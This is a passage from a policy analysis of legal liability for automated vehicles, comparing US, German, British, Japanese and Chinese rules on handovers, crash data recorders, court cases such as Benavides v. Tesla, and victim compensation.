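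Sometimes a party other than the manufacturer can prevent crashes at the lowest cost. If a road authority could prevent the same 40 injuries by lighting some dangerous crossings for $12 million, the authority would be responsible under Calabresi's approach. Mistakes in the driving software are easier to assign to the manufacturer, since neither the customer nor the pedestrian can rewrite the code. Inadani gave the Japanese panel much the same reason for moving responsibility from the driver to the developer.

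Too much liability also causes problems. If courts regularly awarded twice the real harm, the manufacturer would gain by spending up to $80 million to prevent $40 million of injuries. It might spend that much, or decide not to sell the car.

### Evidence that uncertainty delays deployment

How much a delay matters depends on how safe the cars are. *Testimony of Jeff Farrah* (2026) puts American road deaths in 2024 at over 39,000. Farrah is the chief executive of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, whose members include Honda, Ford, General Motors and Waymo. If automated cars did 1% of the country's driving at half the usual death rate, keeping them off the road for a year would result in about 195 more deaths. If their death rate were a fifth higher than usual, the same delay would prevent about 78 deaths. Waymo's crash rates, examined in a later section, support the optimistic assumption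 for its own taxis, but they don't necessarily apply to other companies' cars.

The claim that unclear law causes delay is harder to establish. In the Digital Agency minutes, Kono cited a minor collision involving a self-driving vehicle in the athletes' village at the Tokyo Olympics. He said that inquiries into who was responsible had taken an extremely long time and that people had already pointed to a chilling effect, but he gave no figures. A slow investigation is also a somewhat different problem from an unclear law, and faster investigators might have solved it.

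Greenberg Traurig's lawyers write that some carmakers retreated from Level 3 "precisely because of this liability risk", but they name no company and offer no evidence. BMW's system was expensive and worked only in slow motorway traffic, which may be enough to explain the retreat. Perhaps, as the S&P analysts believe, fear of liability kept those limits narrow. If so, the companies feared a liability they already knew they had, and writing it into a statute would not remove it.

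The Senate Commerce Committee blames slow adoption on missing federal standards and conflicting state laws. This explanation is plausible for a company that wants to run trucks across several states, but it concerns permission to operate at least as much as who pays after a crash. The committee also does not measure the delay.

Firmer evidence comes from medical implants. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) found that patenting of implants in the United States fell sharply after suppliers of certain polymers came to face a much greater risk of lawsuits. This supports the idea that liability can hold back useful products, even when the company worried about lawsuits is a supplier and not the maker. But the study measured the effect of higher liability risk, and it is uncertain how much of that effect clearer rules would have removed.

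Deployment in the United States is also hard to reconcile with the view that rules must come first. Congress has passed no national liability statute for automated cars, yet Waymo gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *Fortune*'s *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Farrah told senators that the United States leads the world and that its progress came "in the absence of a federal policy framework", though he thinks a framework would have helped companies do even better.

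Waymo's position is unusual, though, because it both develops the software and runs the taxis, so uncertainty about how companies would divide the damages affects it little. That uncertainty would matter more to a carmaker that buys its software from a separate developer. Waymo also operates under existing law. Farrah counts 26 states with statutes on deployment, many of which deal with insurance, and state injury law covers much of what those statutes leave out.

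Waymo's growth shows that companies can deploy automated cars before legislators settle liability. It does not rule out the possibility that clearer law would bring in more companies sooner, because deployment figures do not include services that cautious companies never launched.

### The case for waiting

Early rules may write into law what officials and engineers believe at the time, and some of it will be wrong. Inadani raised this problem at the Japanese panel's first meeting, arguing that regulators know less than the companies they regulate and that their rules go out of date. Rather than leave everything to the courts, he wanted performance requirements, which say what a car must achieve and let the company choose the method. He also wanted the panel to consider strict liability so that companies would keep managing the risks. This approach requires fewer early decisions than a detailed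 code, and they are easier to revise.

The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill before the US House, shows how a definition can cause trouble. It would regulate only systems at Level 3 and above, as defined in the April 2021 SAE scale, according to Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026). If the scale were revised, the transport secretary would have 120 days to decide whether to adopt the new version. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thinks the threshold is in the wrong place. In *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce* (2026), he said that Level 2 cars had been involved in significantly more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. There are also vastly more Level 2 cars, so this does not show that they are more dangerous per mile. But it does show that a federal law starting at Level 3 would leave out the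 cars involved in most of the deaths and injuries so far.

Courts can work with existing law. Greenberg Traurig's lawyers report that courts increasingly treat an automated driving system as a product, like brakes or airbags. Lawsuits can also expose dangerous designs. In a letter to Congress, Center for Justice & Democracy (2021) and other groups claimed that the public would never have learned of exploding Ford Pintos or faulty General Motors ignition switches if every case had gone to private arbitration. That probably overstates it, but a lawsuit does let an injured person demand internal documents. Leaving the rules to courts is hard on the first victims, who may need expert witnesses and several years to sue several companies, and courts in different states may still disagree.

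A law that made the manufacturer pay for every injury that happened while its system was driving would be clear. A company that asks for clarity but rejects such a law wants its liability to be smaller as well as more predictable. That may be reasonable when a pedestrian steps out too late for any car to stop, the kind of crash that worried JAMA. But legislators should then treat the company's request as a question of who should bear the loss.

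Congress has already passed one very predictable rule that reduces liability. The Graves Amendment of 2005 stops people from suing car rental companies over their customers' careless driving. Beecher Local's *Build America 250 Act would help Uber, Lyft with lawsuits* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved a version for ride-hailing and delivery companies. That version would leave an injured person with fewer companies to sue, but it concerns drivers' negligence, so its effect on driverless taxis is uncertain.

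### The American dispute over the right to sue

A dispute over lawsuits has already helped defeat one federal bill. The House passed an earlier SELF DRIVE Act unanimously in 2017, but it died in the Senate amid objections from Democrats and trial lawyers about the right to sue, according to Claims Journal's *Self-Driving Car Bill Reintroduced in House Minus Biggest Backer* (2020). The trial lawyers' trade body, the American Association for Justice, said it could support the wording on arbitration and state-law claims in a Senate bill called AV START, but came out against the bill within days because of changes to other sections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Cars Stall in Congress as Trial Lawyers Drop Support*.

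Hinkle (2020), in *Testimony of Daniel Hinkle for the American Association for Justice*, told a House committee that the trial lawyers' association exists to safeguard victims' rights and promote injury prevention. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, argues that an industry that profits from crashes has become the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers do earn their living from injuries, but carmakers also save money when fewer people can sue, so pointing to motives does little to support either side's case.

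The present bill, which the Ohio Republican Bob Latta introduced on 5 February 2026, contains no general rule about who pays after a crash. It would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case before selling an automated driving system. Federal law would then override, or "preempt", any state ban on the system's sale and any state demand for its own crash reports from the manufacturer, but states would keep their powers over traffic law and insurance. The bill's savings clause provides that compliance with the safety-case and crash-reporting duties "does not exempt a person from liability at common law". Greenberg Traurig's lawyers conclude that injured people could still sue a company that had fully complied with the bill.

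In a joint letter, the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026), several consumer groups objected to the draft that circulated in January. They called the savings clause extremely ambiguous and feared that it would endanger state negligence and product claims. They described the safety case, which the manufacturer would keep and show to regulators only on demand, as "a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves". The draft defined the system itself as the driver, but the groups wanted the law to name the manufacturer, because nobody can fine software or hold it negligent.

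*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) helps to explain their concern about savings clauses. An injured driver argued that her 1987 Accord should have had an airbag. Federal vehicle law already contained a nearly identical clause preserving common-law liability, but the Supreme Court still ruled for Honda, five to four. Federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose between airbags and other restraints, and the majority thought a state-law duty to fit airbags would conflict with that choice. A future federal standard that deliberately left developers a choice of sensors might block some lawsuits in the same way.

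The groups also wanted Congress to ban forced arbitration, in which customers give up the right to go to court when they accept a company's terms. They said Waymo already uses such terms. These would normally affect a passenger who had accepted them in an app, while someone like Ben, hit by the taxi in the street, would have agreed to nothing. The text Latta introduced contains no such ban.

In the United States, carmakers have mostly talked about issues other than liability. Farrah's long list of requests to the Senate includes safety cases, a national crash database and changes to design standards, but no rule on who compensates victims. Honda praised Latta's bill for aiming at "a single national standard", and Tesla welcomed a national framework, according to Fox News. Cruz did call for "liability clarity" in his February remarks, but did not explain what that would involve. Honda's position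 is very different in Japan, where JAMA put responsibility at the centre. Carmakers may say less about liability in the United States because they find American injury law familiar enough to accept, or because they remember what happened to the earlier bills.

The bill divided Congress even without new limits on lawsuits. A House subcommittee advanced it by 12 votes to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her name and voted against the draft, though she still expected the parties to agree eventually.

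Rules for driverless trucks have advanced more easily. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a much larger transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, which the House transportation committee approved by 62 votes to 2 in May. Its section on trucks would give the transport department two years to write a safety standard. Manufacturers would have to show that a truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one. The bill would override state rules only narrowly, according to Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act*, and juries would still decide liability, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Most of the bill concerns roads, bridges and transit, so the vote is weak evidence of agreement about automated trucks.

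Companies are going ahead before Congress finishes. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported in August that driverless trucks were moving from testing to deployment despite public wariness and some litigation. *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was also working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. If those requirements take effect before Congress addresses liability, judges will have to decide, as they did in *Geier*, which state lawsuits can still go forward.

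## Establishing whether the car or the person was driving

In Germany, Britain and Japan, the duties of the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car depend on whether the automated driving system is engaged. China may adopt a similar distinction. Li Xiumei (2026) reported in *Beijing Business Today* that a draft traffic law, which went to the legislature in August 2026, would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for violations while the system is active. Ordinary rules would apply the rest of the time.

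It is often easy to tell whether a system was engaged, because the driver presses a switch, a light comes on and a computer stores the time. In Britain, the government's authorisation for each self-driving feature must state how people engage and disengage it, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

But drivers can misunderstand which system is on. The Honda Legend, the Level 3 car that Honda leased out in Japan, had two features that let drivers take their hands off the wheel. According to Honda (2021), a light on the steering wheel showed that the assisted-driving feature was on, and blue lights on the dashboard also came on when the Level 3 feature, Traffic Jam Pilot, took over. A driver who misread the lights might start watching television while she was still legally the driver.

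### A handover, second by second

Suppose Anna, the driver in the earlier example, now has a Level 3 car. It is driving her along a motorway at 50 km/h in heavy traffic while she watches a film, and the traffic ahead begins to clear. The timings below come from UN Regulation 157, the 2020 international standard for Level 3 motorway systems.

At second 0, the system detects that it will soon leave its operating conditions and issues a takeover request, using a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. It must keep driving in the meantime. At this speed, the car covers about 14 metres every second.

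By second 4, if Anna has not responded, the warnings must become stronger and include something she can feel, such as the vibrating seat belt in Honda's car.

Once ten seconds have passed, and the car has travelled about 139 metres, the system may begin an emergency stop. It switches on the hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 metres per second squared. Braking at that limit would stop the car in about three and a half seconds and 24 metres. Honda's car also sounds its horn and moves to the hard shoulder if there is one. After a severe fault, the system can begin the stop without waiting ten seconds.

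Anna can take over at any point before the car stops. The regulation requires her to be holding the steering wheel when she does, so that an accidental knock on the brake pedal does not leave the car with nobody driving it.

Ten seconds is not always enough for a driver to take back control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. The participants took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. People would probably hurry in an emergency, but they might drive worse once they had taken over.

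The three countries make different demands on Anna during these seconds.

| Stage | Germany | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system is driving and has issued no request | She may turn away from the road, but must take over if it is obvious that the system should no longer be driving | She commits no offence arising from how the car drives | She may watch a screen, but must be able to notice at once that the operating conditions have ended |
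| The system has issued a request and time remains | She must take over without undue delay | She keeps her immunity until the time runs out | She must take over immediately |
| Time has run out and the car is stopping itself | She has broken her duty, unless she had a good excuse | She loses her immunity | She has broken her duty, unless she had a good excuse |
| She has taken over | She has a driver's usual duties | She has a driver's usual duties, with protection for what the car did earlier | She has a driver's usual duties |

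Under Germany's road traffic law, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)*, Anna is the driver even while the system is steering. She may look away but must remain "wahrnehmungsbereit", or ready to perceive. If heavy snow began to fall, she might have to notice it and take over even if the system issued no request.

The German law also requires the system to give her "sufficient" time, but does not say how many seconds that is. In *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017), the consumer federation vzbv objected that the original bill did not define when a request came in time. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, complained in a paper published by the Bundestag that the bill shifted the remaining risks largely onto the driver. The UN timings have since filled much of the gap left by "sufficient" for approved motorway systems, but a court still has to decide whether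 a particular person delayed unreasonably.

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, Anna would be a user-in-charge, a role the law commissions devised, and her immunity would not depend on what she noticed before the request. The British rule is easier to apply than the German one because the car can record when the period for taking back control ends, whereas a German court has to infer what was obvious to someone watching a film. The relevant sections did not take effect when Parliament passed the Act, and the government has been aiming to implement it in the second half of 2027.

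In Japan, Anna would also remain the driver. The road traffic law lets her use a screen only while the operating conditions hold and she can respond at once if they end. Honda told customers that they could watch television while Traffic Jam Pilot was driving, but in a footnote to the same press release it asked them to drive safely while "paying constant attention to your surroundings". Customers would have had trouble doing both, though the contradiction may have arisen because the footnote also covered the car's assisted-driving features.

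### When the system disengages just before impact

Suppose instead that Anna's system detects a stationary lorry only one second before impact. It sounds an alarm and switches itself off 14 metres away, and the car hits the lorry before Anna can reach the brake. A court that asked only whether the system was engaged at the moment of impact would have to conclude that Anna was driving.

Li reported that people in the Chinese industry were worried about this kind of case. Crashes involving assisted driving provide evidence of something similar. In 2022, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, an assisted-driving feature, had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before the first impact. A driver who looks up and brakes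 at the last moment also switches Autopilot off, so the timing does not show that Tesla designed it to switch off to avoid blame.

Crash statistics usually count an automated system as involved if it was on within a fixed period before the crash. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged in the previous 30 seconds. Tesla, in its own safety figures, counts a crash if Autopilot was active within five seconds of the impact. These periods stop companies from leaving out crashes because the system switched off just before impact, but they are too crude for deciding who was responsible. Someone who takes over calmly, drives for 20 seconds and then hits a tree should not be able to blame the software because it was recently on.

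Under the British Act, liability depends on what caused the crash. Its part on *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024) provides that a person who has taken over still commits no offence if the act that would otherwise be an offence results from something the car did earlier. The person loses this protection if their own driving after taking over also contributed and fell below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Anna's only failure in her one second was not stopping, and no careful driver could have stopped in that time, so she would be protected. She would lose that protection if she had had eight seconds and spent them finishing a text message.

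German law would probably lead to the same result for a different reason. It requires the driver to take over without undue delay, and nobody can do that faster than a human can react. But Anna might have more to prove. In a compensation claim, German law presumes that the driver was at fault until she shows that she took proper care, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a briefing from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). She would need data showing that the warning came too late.

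Regulation 157 tries to prevent the problem by forbidding a system to end an emergency manoeuvre until the danger has passed or the driver has switched the system off. An approved Level 3 car that recognised the lorry would therefore have to keep braking. The rule helps less if the system never recognises the lorry, or if Anna grabs the wheel in panic and ends the manoeuvre herself. If she did that, a court would have to judge a split-second decision she made after the car's design had encouraged her to watch a film.

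### What Honda's Legend recorded

Honda offered only 100 of these Legends, on lease, from March 2021. Traffic Jam Pilot worked on expressways, in or near a traffic jam, with other vehicles ahead and behind. It engaged only below about 30 km/h and could then keep driving at up to about 50 km/h. Handovers were therefore likely as traffic sped up.

Kuki, the Honda engineer who spoke to the Japanese panel, described the car's recorder in *Honda LEGEND の トラフィックジャムパイロット における データ記録（DSSADおよびその他）の概要* (Kuki, 2024). It was mainly a log of events. The car stored an entry whenever:

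- the system started or stopped driving, including whether the driver had used the switch or the steering wheel to stop it
- the system issued a takeover request, whether for a planned event such as leaving the expressway, an unexpected change in conditions, a fault or a driver who seemed unable to respond
- the system limited or blocked something the driver did
- the system began or ended an emergency manoeuvre, or began an emergency stop
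- the car detected a collision or a serious fault.

Each entry included the cause, the position, the date and the time to the nearest second. The car did not store the software version, though Honda could work it out from its update history.

The car also stored measurements of how it was moving, such as acceleration and steering angle, when it made an emergency manoeuvre or detected a collision. For takeover requests and emergency stops, it kept these measurements only if it also detected a collision. If the car brushed a motorcyclist too lightly to detect the contact, the log might include the takeover request but no measurements of what the car did next.

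Two control units each kept a copy of the data, on separate branches of a system that Honda had duplicated for safety. The airbag unit signalled both in a crash. If the crash destroyed one unit, investigators could try to read the other.

While the system was driving, cameras filmed the surroundings at a resolution too low to read number plates. Honda did not guarantee that the video would survive, because the car eventually recorded over it. The law did not require the video, but it could have been the best evidence of whether the system had missed something visible.

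A log entry accurate only to the second may not settle a dispute about the last second before a crash. If the log records both the system stopping and the collision at 14:05:32, the car could have travelled up to 14 metres between the two. The braking and steering measurements might show what happened in that time. Honda had not had to test this in practice as of April 2024, when Kuki told the panel that there had been no accidents.

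### Rules for driving records

An event data recorder (EDR), which many ordinary cars have, captures speed, braking and other measurements for a few seconds around a crash. A data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD) keeps a much longer log of who or what was driving. UN Regulation 160 covers EDRs, and Regulation 157 covers DSSADs for Level 3 motorway systems, according to the *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* from UNECE, the United Nations commission that hosts the negotiations.

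| | Regulation 157 | Japan's standard | German law for Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main events recorded | System on or off, takeover requests, driver overrides, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, serious faults | System on or off, takeover requests, driver unable to take over | Changes of control, takeover requests, technical faults |
| Details stored | Date, time, reason and software version | Time of each event | Time and satellite position |
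| How long data are kept | Left to national law | Six months or 2,500 events | Six months, or three years after a crash |

The UN rules partly solve the problem of events that occur in the same second by requiring the recorder to preserve their order. They also require the data to survive an impact as severe as those in standard crash tests, and to be readable even if the car has lost its main power supply.

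Japan's storage limit of 2,500 events, which Honda (2020) described when it received approval for the Legend, works out to about 14 events a day over six months. A car that logged 20 a day would reach the limit in about four months. After a serious crash the car will probably be off the road, so new events are unlikely to overwrite the data. After a minor one, the owner may keep driving, and if a cyclist makes a claim several months later, new events could have replaced those from the crash.

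German law can also require the data to be deleted before a victim's time to sue runs out. Victims normally have three years to sue, but that period starts only at the end of the year in which they learn of their claim. Someone injured in January 2027 can usually sue until the end of 2030, but the law requires the car's data to be deleted in January 2030. In Britain, the law commissions avoided this problem by recommending that companies keep the data for 39 months, three months longer than the usual limit for injury claims.

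Countries have been working towards more uniform rules for these recorders. The UN's vehicle forum endorsed guidance on them in June 2025, according to UNECE's *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving (DSSAD)* (2025). Negotiators then moved the guidance into an annex of the new regulation for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and put some general requirements in the regulation's main text.

Hatano proposed listing in advance the events that start a recording, but he acknowledged in the Digital Agency minutes that an event nobody foresaw may not trigger one. That may be the event investigators most want to understand. Imai thought companies would fail to record many near misses if they never revised the list, and Hatano agreed that they would have to review it.

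### Who can get the data

A car's owner may have a legal right to its data but no way to read them. Honda's *Event Data Recorders*, a page from a manual for the Indian market, says that the data belong to the owner and that other people normally need the owner's permission. It also says that Honda, its dealers and its repairers may read the data for technical diagnosis and research. Li's industry sources said that in China only carmakers hold the system logs, so owners and insurers struggle to obtain them.

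In Germany, after a crash involving a Level 3 car, its keeper must arrange for third parties to receive the data if they need them to make or resist a claim. Hoeren (2018), in *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten*, argued that this gives everyone involved in the accident a right to the data, and that they need only make a credible case for it, not prove it fully. So Ben could demand the data from Anna if she were the keeper. But she might not know how to extract them, and could have good reason not to try. *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, from the motorists' club ADAC, pointed out that the law did not settle where companies should store the data or how people entitled to see them would get access.

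The German rules for Level 4 are more demanding. The keeper must store data including speed, weather, software status and commands from outside the car, for near misses as well as crashes. The manufacturer must build the car so that the keeper can do this. Injured people can again ask the keeper for whatever data they need for their claims.

Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has also let people who own or rent a connected product obtain data from it and pass them to someone else, such as an insurer. An injured pedestrian does not gain this right because they are not a user of the car. In the United States, a 2015 federal law gives a car's owner or lessee control over the data in its event data recorder, and outsiders usually need consent or a court order.

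The record of who was driving might show that the system was engaged when the car hit Ben, but not why the system failed to detect him. To prove a defect, he might also need the sensor data, the software and the company's test results. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, limited access to system data is a serious obstacle for German claimants trying to prove that a manufacturer broke its duties.

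The Japanese panel argued about this after Kuki's talk, according to the minutes (Digital Agency, *The 5th Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Social Rules*, 2024). Inadani warned that heavier liability could give companies more reason to hide unfavourable data. Takahashi, another panel member, suggested making manufacturers disprove a victim's claim. Inadani thought this could help, but expected companies to produce only the evidence that suited them. Takahashi compared the problem to medical negligence. He said a hospital he had sued about 20 years earlier did not hand over its records, but that penalties had since ended such refusals.

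Hatano replied that automated cars already record more than ordinary ones, and that it was strange to single them out in a debate about proving defects. He was right that the compulsory log is an improvement, but the victim of an ordinary crash can often show that a driver was careless, whereas the evidence needed to show that an automated car was at fault may be on the manufacturer's computers.

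### *Benavides v. Tesla*

With assisted driving, the person remains the driver, but a court may still have to establish what the car was doing because the manufacturer can share the blame.

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 60 mph, ran off the end of the road and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. The crash killed Benavides Leon and badly injured Angulo.

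Benavides's family and Angulo settled with McGee and sued Tesla. They argued that Tesla should not have let drivers use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for, had done too little to make sure drivers were watching, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee. He had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed, and he accepted that he should have been paying attention.

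On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million, so Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, bringing the total against Tesla to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

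The case also shows why access to data matters. *The Washington Post* reported in August 2025 that the car had sent Tesla a package of crash data within minutes of the collision. Tesla told the plaintiffs it could not find the data, until their expert recovered evidence of the package from the car's computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not hidden anything on purpose. Most victims could not afford to hire such an expert.

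Courts elsewhere may divide the blame differently. In April 2018, a Tesla using Autopilot near Yokohama accelerated into a group of people who had stopped after an earlier crash, killing a motorcyclist and injuring two others. A Japanese court convicted the driver of negligent driving but did not decide whether Autopilot was defective, because it was unclear whether the system had malfunctioned or reached its limits. The motorcyclist's family sued Tesla in California, where a court dismissed the case because it thought Japan was the better place to hear it.

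*The mock civil trial for a hypothetical crash caused by a vehicle* (Kitazaki, Akamatsu and colleagues, 2023) describes a staged trial in which Japanese engineers and lawyers explored the question of design. In the scenario, a car with an assisted-driving feature was following a lorry at 80 km/h, with its cruising speed set to 120 km/h. The lorry changed lanes, revealing an object on the road, and the car accelerated towards it. The driver swerved and overturned the car. An expert on human behaviour testified that people monitoring a machine start missing more after about 30 minutes, and that this driver had been monitoring the car for two hours.

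The court found no defect in the design, partly because the car met the official standards. But it decided the manufacturer and the dealer had explained the feature badly. It held the driver 60% responsible and awarded him $107,000 of the $268,000 he claimed. The trial set no precedent, and the injured person was the driver, so the result is little help in predicting what a court would award an injured bystander.

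### How people divide blame between driver and car

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that people tend to blame whoever was nearest when a complicated system fails, even if that person had little control over it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compared such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a collision, except that the person protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the driver.

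One of Elish's cases was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the startled pilots stalled the aircraft. Public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. A driver who has to take over from a Level 3 system in an emergency is in a similar position, usually with much less training. Elish's argument is weaker for someone like McGee, who knew he was supposed to be watching the road and chose to look for his phone.

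Her evidence came from case studies. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested a related idea in experiments in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*. They asked people to read about a car that had killed a pedestrian and rate how much blame each party deserved. Every car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

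In some versions, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly intervened, so only one had made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes. When only one had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine had both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards the makers of defective systems, and that national safety rules might work better.

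Later experiments support part of this. *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (Beckers, Siebert and colleagues, 2022) found that people mainly blamed the driver even when they recognised that automation had made the crash harder for the driver to prevent. This is close to the unfairness Elish described.

By contrast, *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (Liu and Du, 2022) found that people judged automation and its creators more harshly for a crash the automation caused than they judged a human for causing an equivalent one. The paper reports four experiments with 1,045 participants in total. *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) also found that people blamed an automated car more than a human driver for the same mistake.

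These results conflict with Awad and colleagues' finding that people treat humans and machines alike when only one of them has made a mistake. They do not directly contradict that study's main finding, which concerned crashes where both had made mistakes. All of these participants were judging short, invented stories. Jurors hear weeks of evidence and have to agree with one another, and they can punish a company as well as assign it a share of the blame. The *Benavides* jury assigned McGee twice as much of the blame as Tesla, and his share was worth about $86 million, but with punitive damages it ordered Tesla to pay nearly three times that amount.

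## Who compensates the victim first

The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash. An injured person has to pay for treatment and rent long before that. Many countries therefore make somebody who is easy to find, usually the car's keeper or an insurer, compensate the victim first and argue about the cause later. Japan, Germany, Britain and South Korea do this for automated cars, and Shanghai makes the companies that run them pay first.

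A victim can use a car's number plate to trace its keeper and insurance policy, but cannot tell from the outside who wrote its software. An insurer can also afford disputes that a victim cannot. If proving that a piece of software was faulty costs $200,000, nobody with a $50,000 injury will try, but an insurer that has paid 100 people hurt by the same fault can spread the expense at $2,000 a claim.

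The drawback is that whoever pays first may have done nothing wrong, while the company that could have prevented the crash pays nothing unless somebody makes a claim against it. When Goto presented the options for civil liability to the Japanese panel in March 2024, he said that compensation law should prevent accidents as well as compensate victims, according to the minutes in the Digital Agency's *Fourth Meeting of the Sub-Working Group on Approaches to Social Rules* (2024). He thought that making the keeper pay protected victims well, but that its effect on accidents depended on whether insurers could recover the money from manufacturers.

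### A pedestrian on a crossing

Suppose Ben is crossing a city street on a green signal, pushing an electric bicycle. A Level 4 taxi with nobody inside fails to recognise him and hits him without braking. One company owns and runs the taxi, and another developed the software. Ben's treatment costs $100,000, his lost earnings and lasting disability add $300,000, and the bicycle was worth $2,000. His injuries therefore cost $400,000, which is about ¥60 million or 2.8 million yuan at 150 yen and 7 yuan to the dollar. Courts in different countries would value the same injuries differently, but using one figure makes the rules easier to compare.

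In each of these countries, Ben could also claim against the producer if he could prove a defect. The countries differ in whether they give him an easier way to get paid.

### Japan: the keeper pays

Ben would claim against the taxi company under Article 3 of Japan's Automobile Liability Security Act. It applies to whoever puts a car into use for their own benefit, which usually means the keeper. Ben has to show only that the operation of the car injured him. According to Nishimura & Asahi's *Robotics/Artificial Intelligence Newsletter* (2019), the company can escape liability only by proving all three of these things:

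- it took due care in operating the car, as did the driver if there was one
- the victim, or a third party other than the driver, acted carelessly or intentionally
- the car had no defect in its structure or function.

The taxi company could probably show due care if it had serviced the taxi and installed the updates. But Ben was crossing on a green signal, so the company would fail the next condition unless a third party was to blame. If Ben had instead walked out against a red signal ten metres ahead of the taxi, the company could point to his carelessness, but it would still have to prove that software written by somebody else had no defect. The journalist Katayama therefore exaggerates only slightly in *Rewriting the Rules of the Road* when he describes Article 3 as absolute liability in practice.

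Japan's transport ministry asked an expert panel whether this arrangement still made sense when software was driving. The panel's March 2018 report recommended keeping it for cars up to Level 4. According to Nishimura & Asahi's summary, the panel reasoned that keepers still control whether a car goes on the road and still benefit from its use. The panel also expected cars at Levels 0 to 4 to share the roads for some time, and wanted victims to be paid quickly. The Jakarta Post reported a more practical reason, the difficulty of proving a defect.

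The panel adapted the conditions to software. A keeper's duty of care would include installing updates on time. A car should be able to drive safely when outside data are wrong or its connection fails, and may count as defective if it cannot. If a faulty map sent the taxi through Ben's crossing, the company could not escape liability just by blaming the mapmaker.

The government adopted the main recommendation in April 2018, but only for a transitional period, which it expected to last from about 2020 to 2025. The ministry's panel had said that Level 5 needed careful thought. In 2024 Inadani asked in what sense a passenger could be said to control an automated car. Sato replied that the ministry's panel had concluded that the company running the service controlled the car, at least for driverless services.

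Ben's money would come from two layers of insurance. The compulsory layer pays up to ¥30 million for a death. For an injury, it pays up to ¥1.2 million for treatment and losses during recovery, plus up to ¥40 million for lasting disability, depending on severity. Goto told the panel that 88.7% of keepers also had voluntary insurance, counting mutual schemes, and that 99.6% of the voluntary policies covering injuries to others had no upper limit. If the taxi company had unlimited cover, Ben would receive his full ¥60 million. About one keeper in nine has only the compulsory layer, and a victim would then depend on the keeper's own money for any losses above its limits. Goto suggested that the government could require driverless services to carry unlimited cover.

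The bicycle falls outside Article 3, so Ben would have to prove under the Civil Code that the taxi company was careless. If the company was not careless, he would have to sue the manufacturer, which hardly anyone would do over a ¥300,000 bicycle. Goto thought this gap was less serious than it looked because most damaged property is cars and buildings whose owners have their own insurance, but that does not help a cyclist whose bicycle is uninsured.

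If a hacker had caused the crash, the 2018 panel would generally treat the taxi like a stolen car. The company would not be liable, and Ben could apply to a government scheme that also covers people hit by uninsured cars. The scheme is funded partly from compulsory insurance premiums and pays no more than compulsory insurance would. But if the company had neglected security or maintenance, it would remain liable under Article 3, and its unlimited policy would pay Ben in full. Oddly, he could therefore receive less if the company had done everything properly than if it had been careless.

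Japanese insurers offer an addition to ordinary policies that can fill this gap. It pays the victim even when the insured person is not legally liable, according to Yokota, who spoke for the General Insurance Association of Japan at the panel's fourth meeting. Ben benefits only if the taxi company bought it.

### Germany: the keeper pays, up to a higher limit

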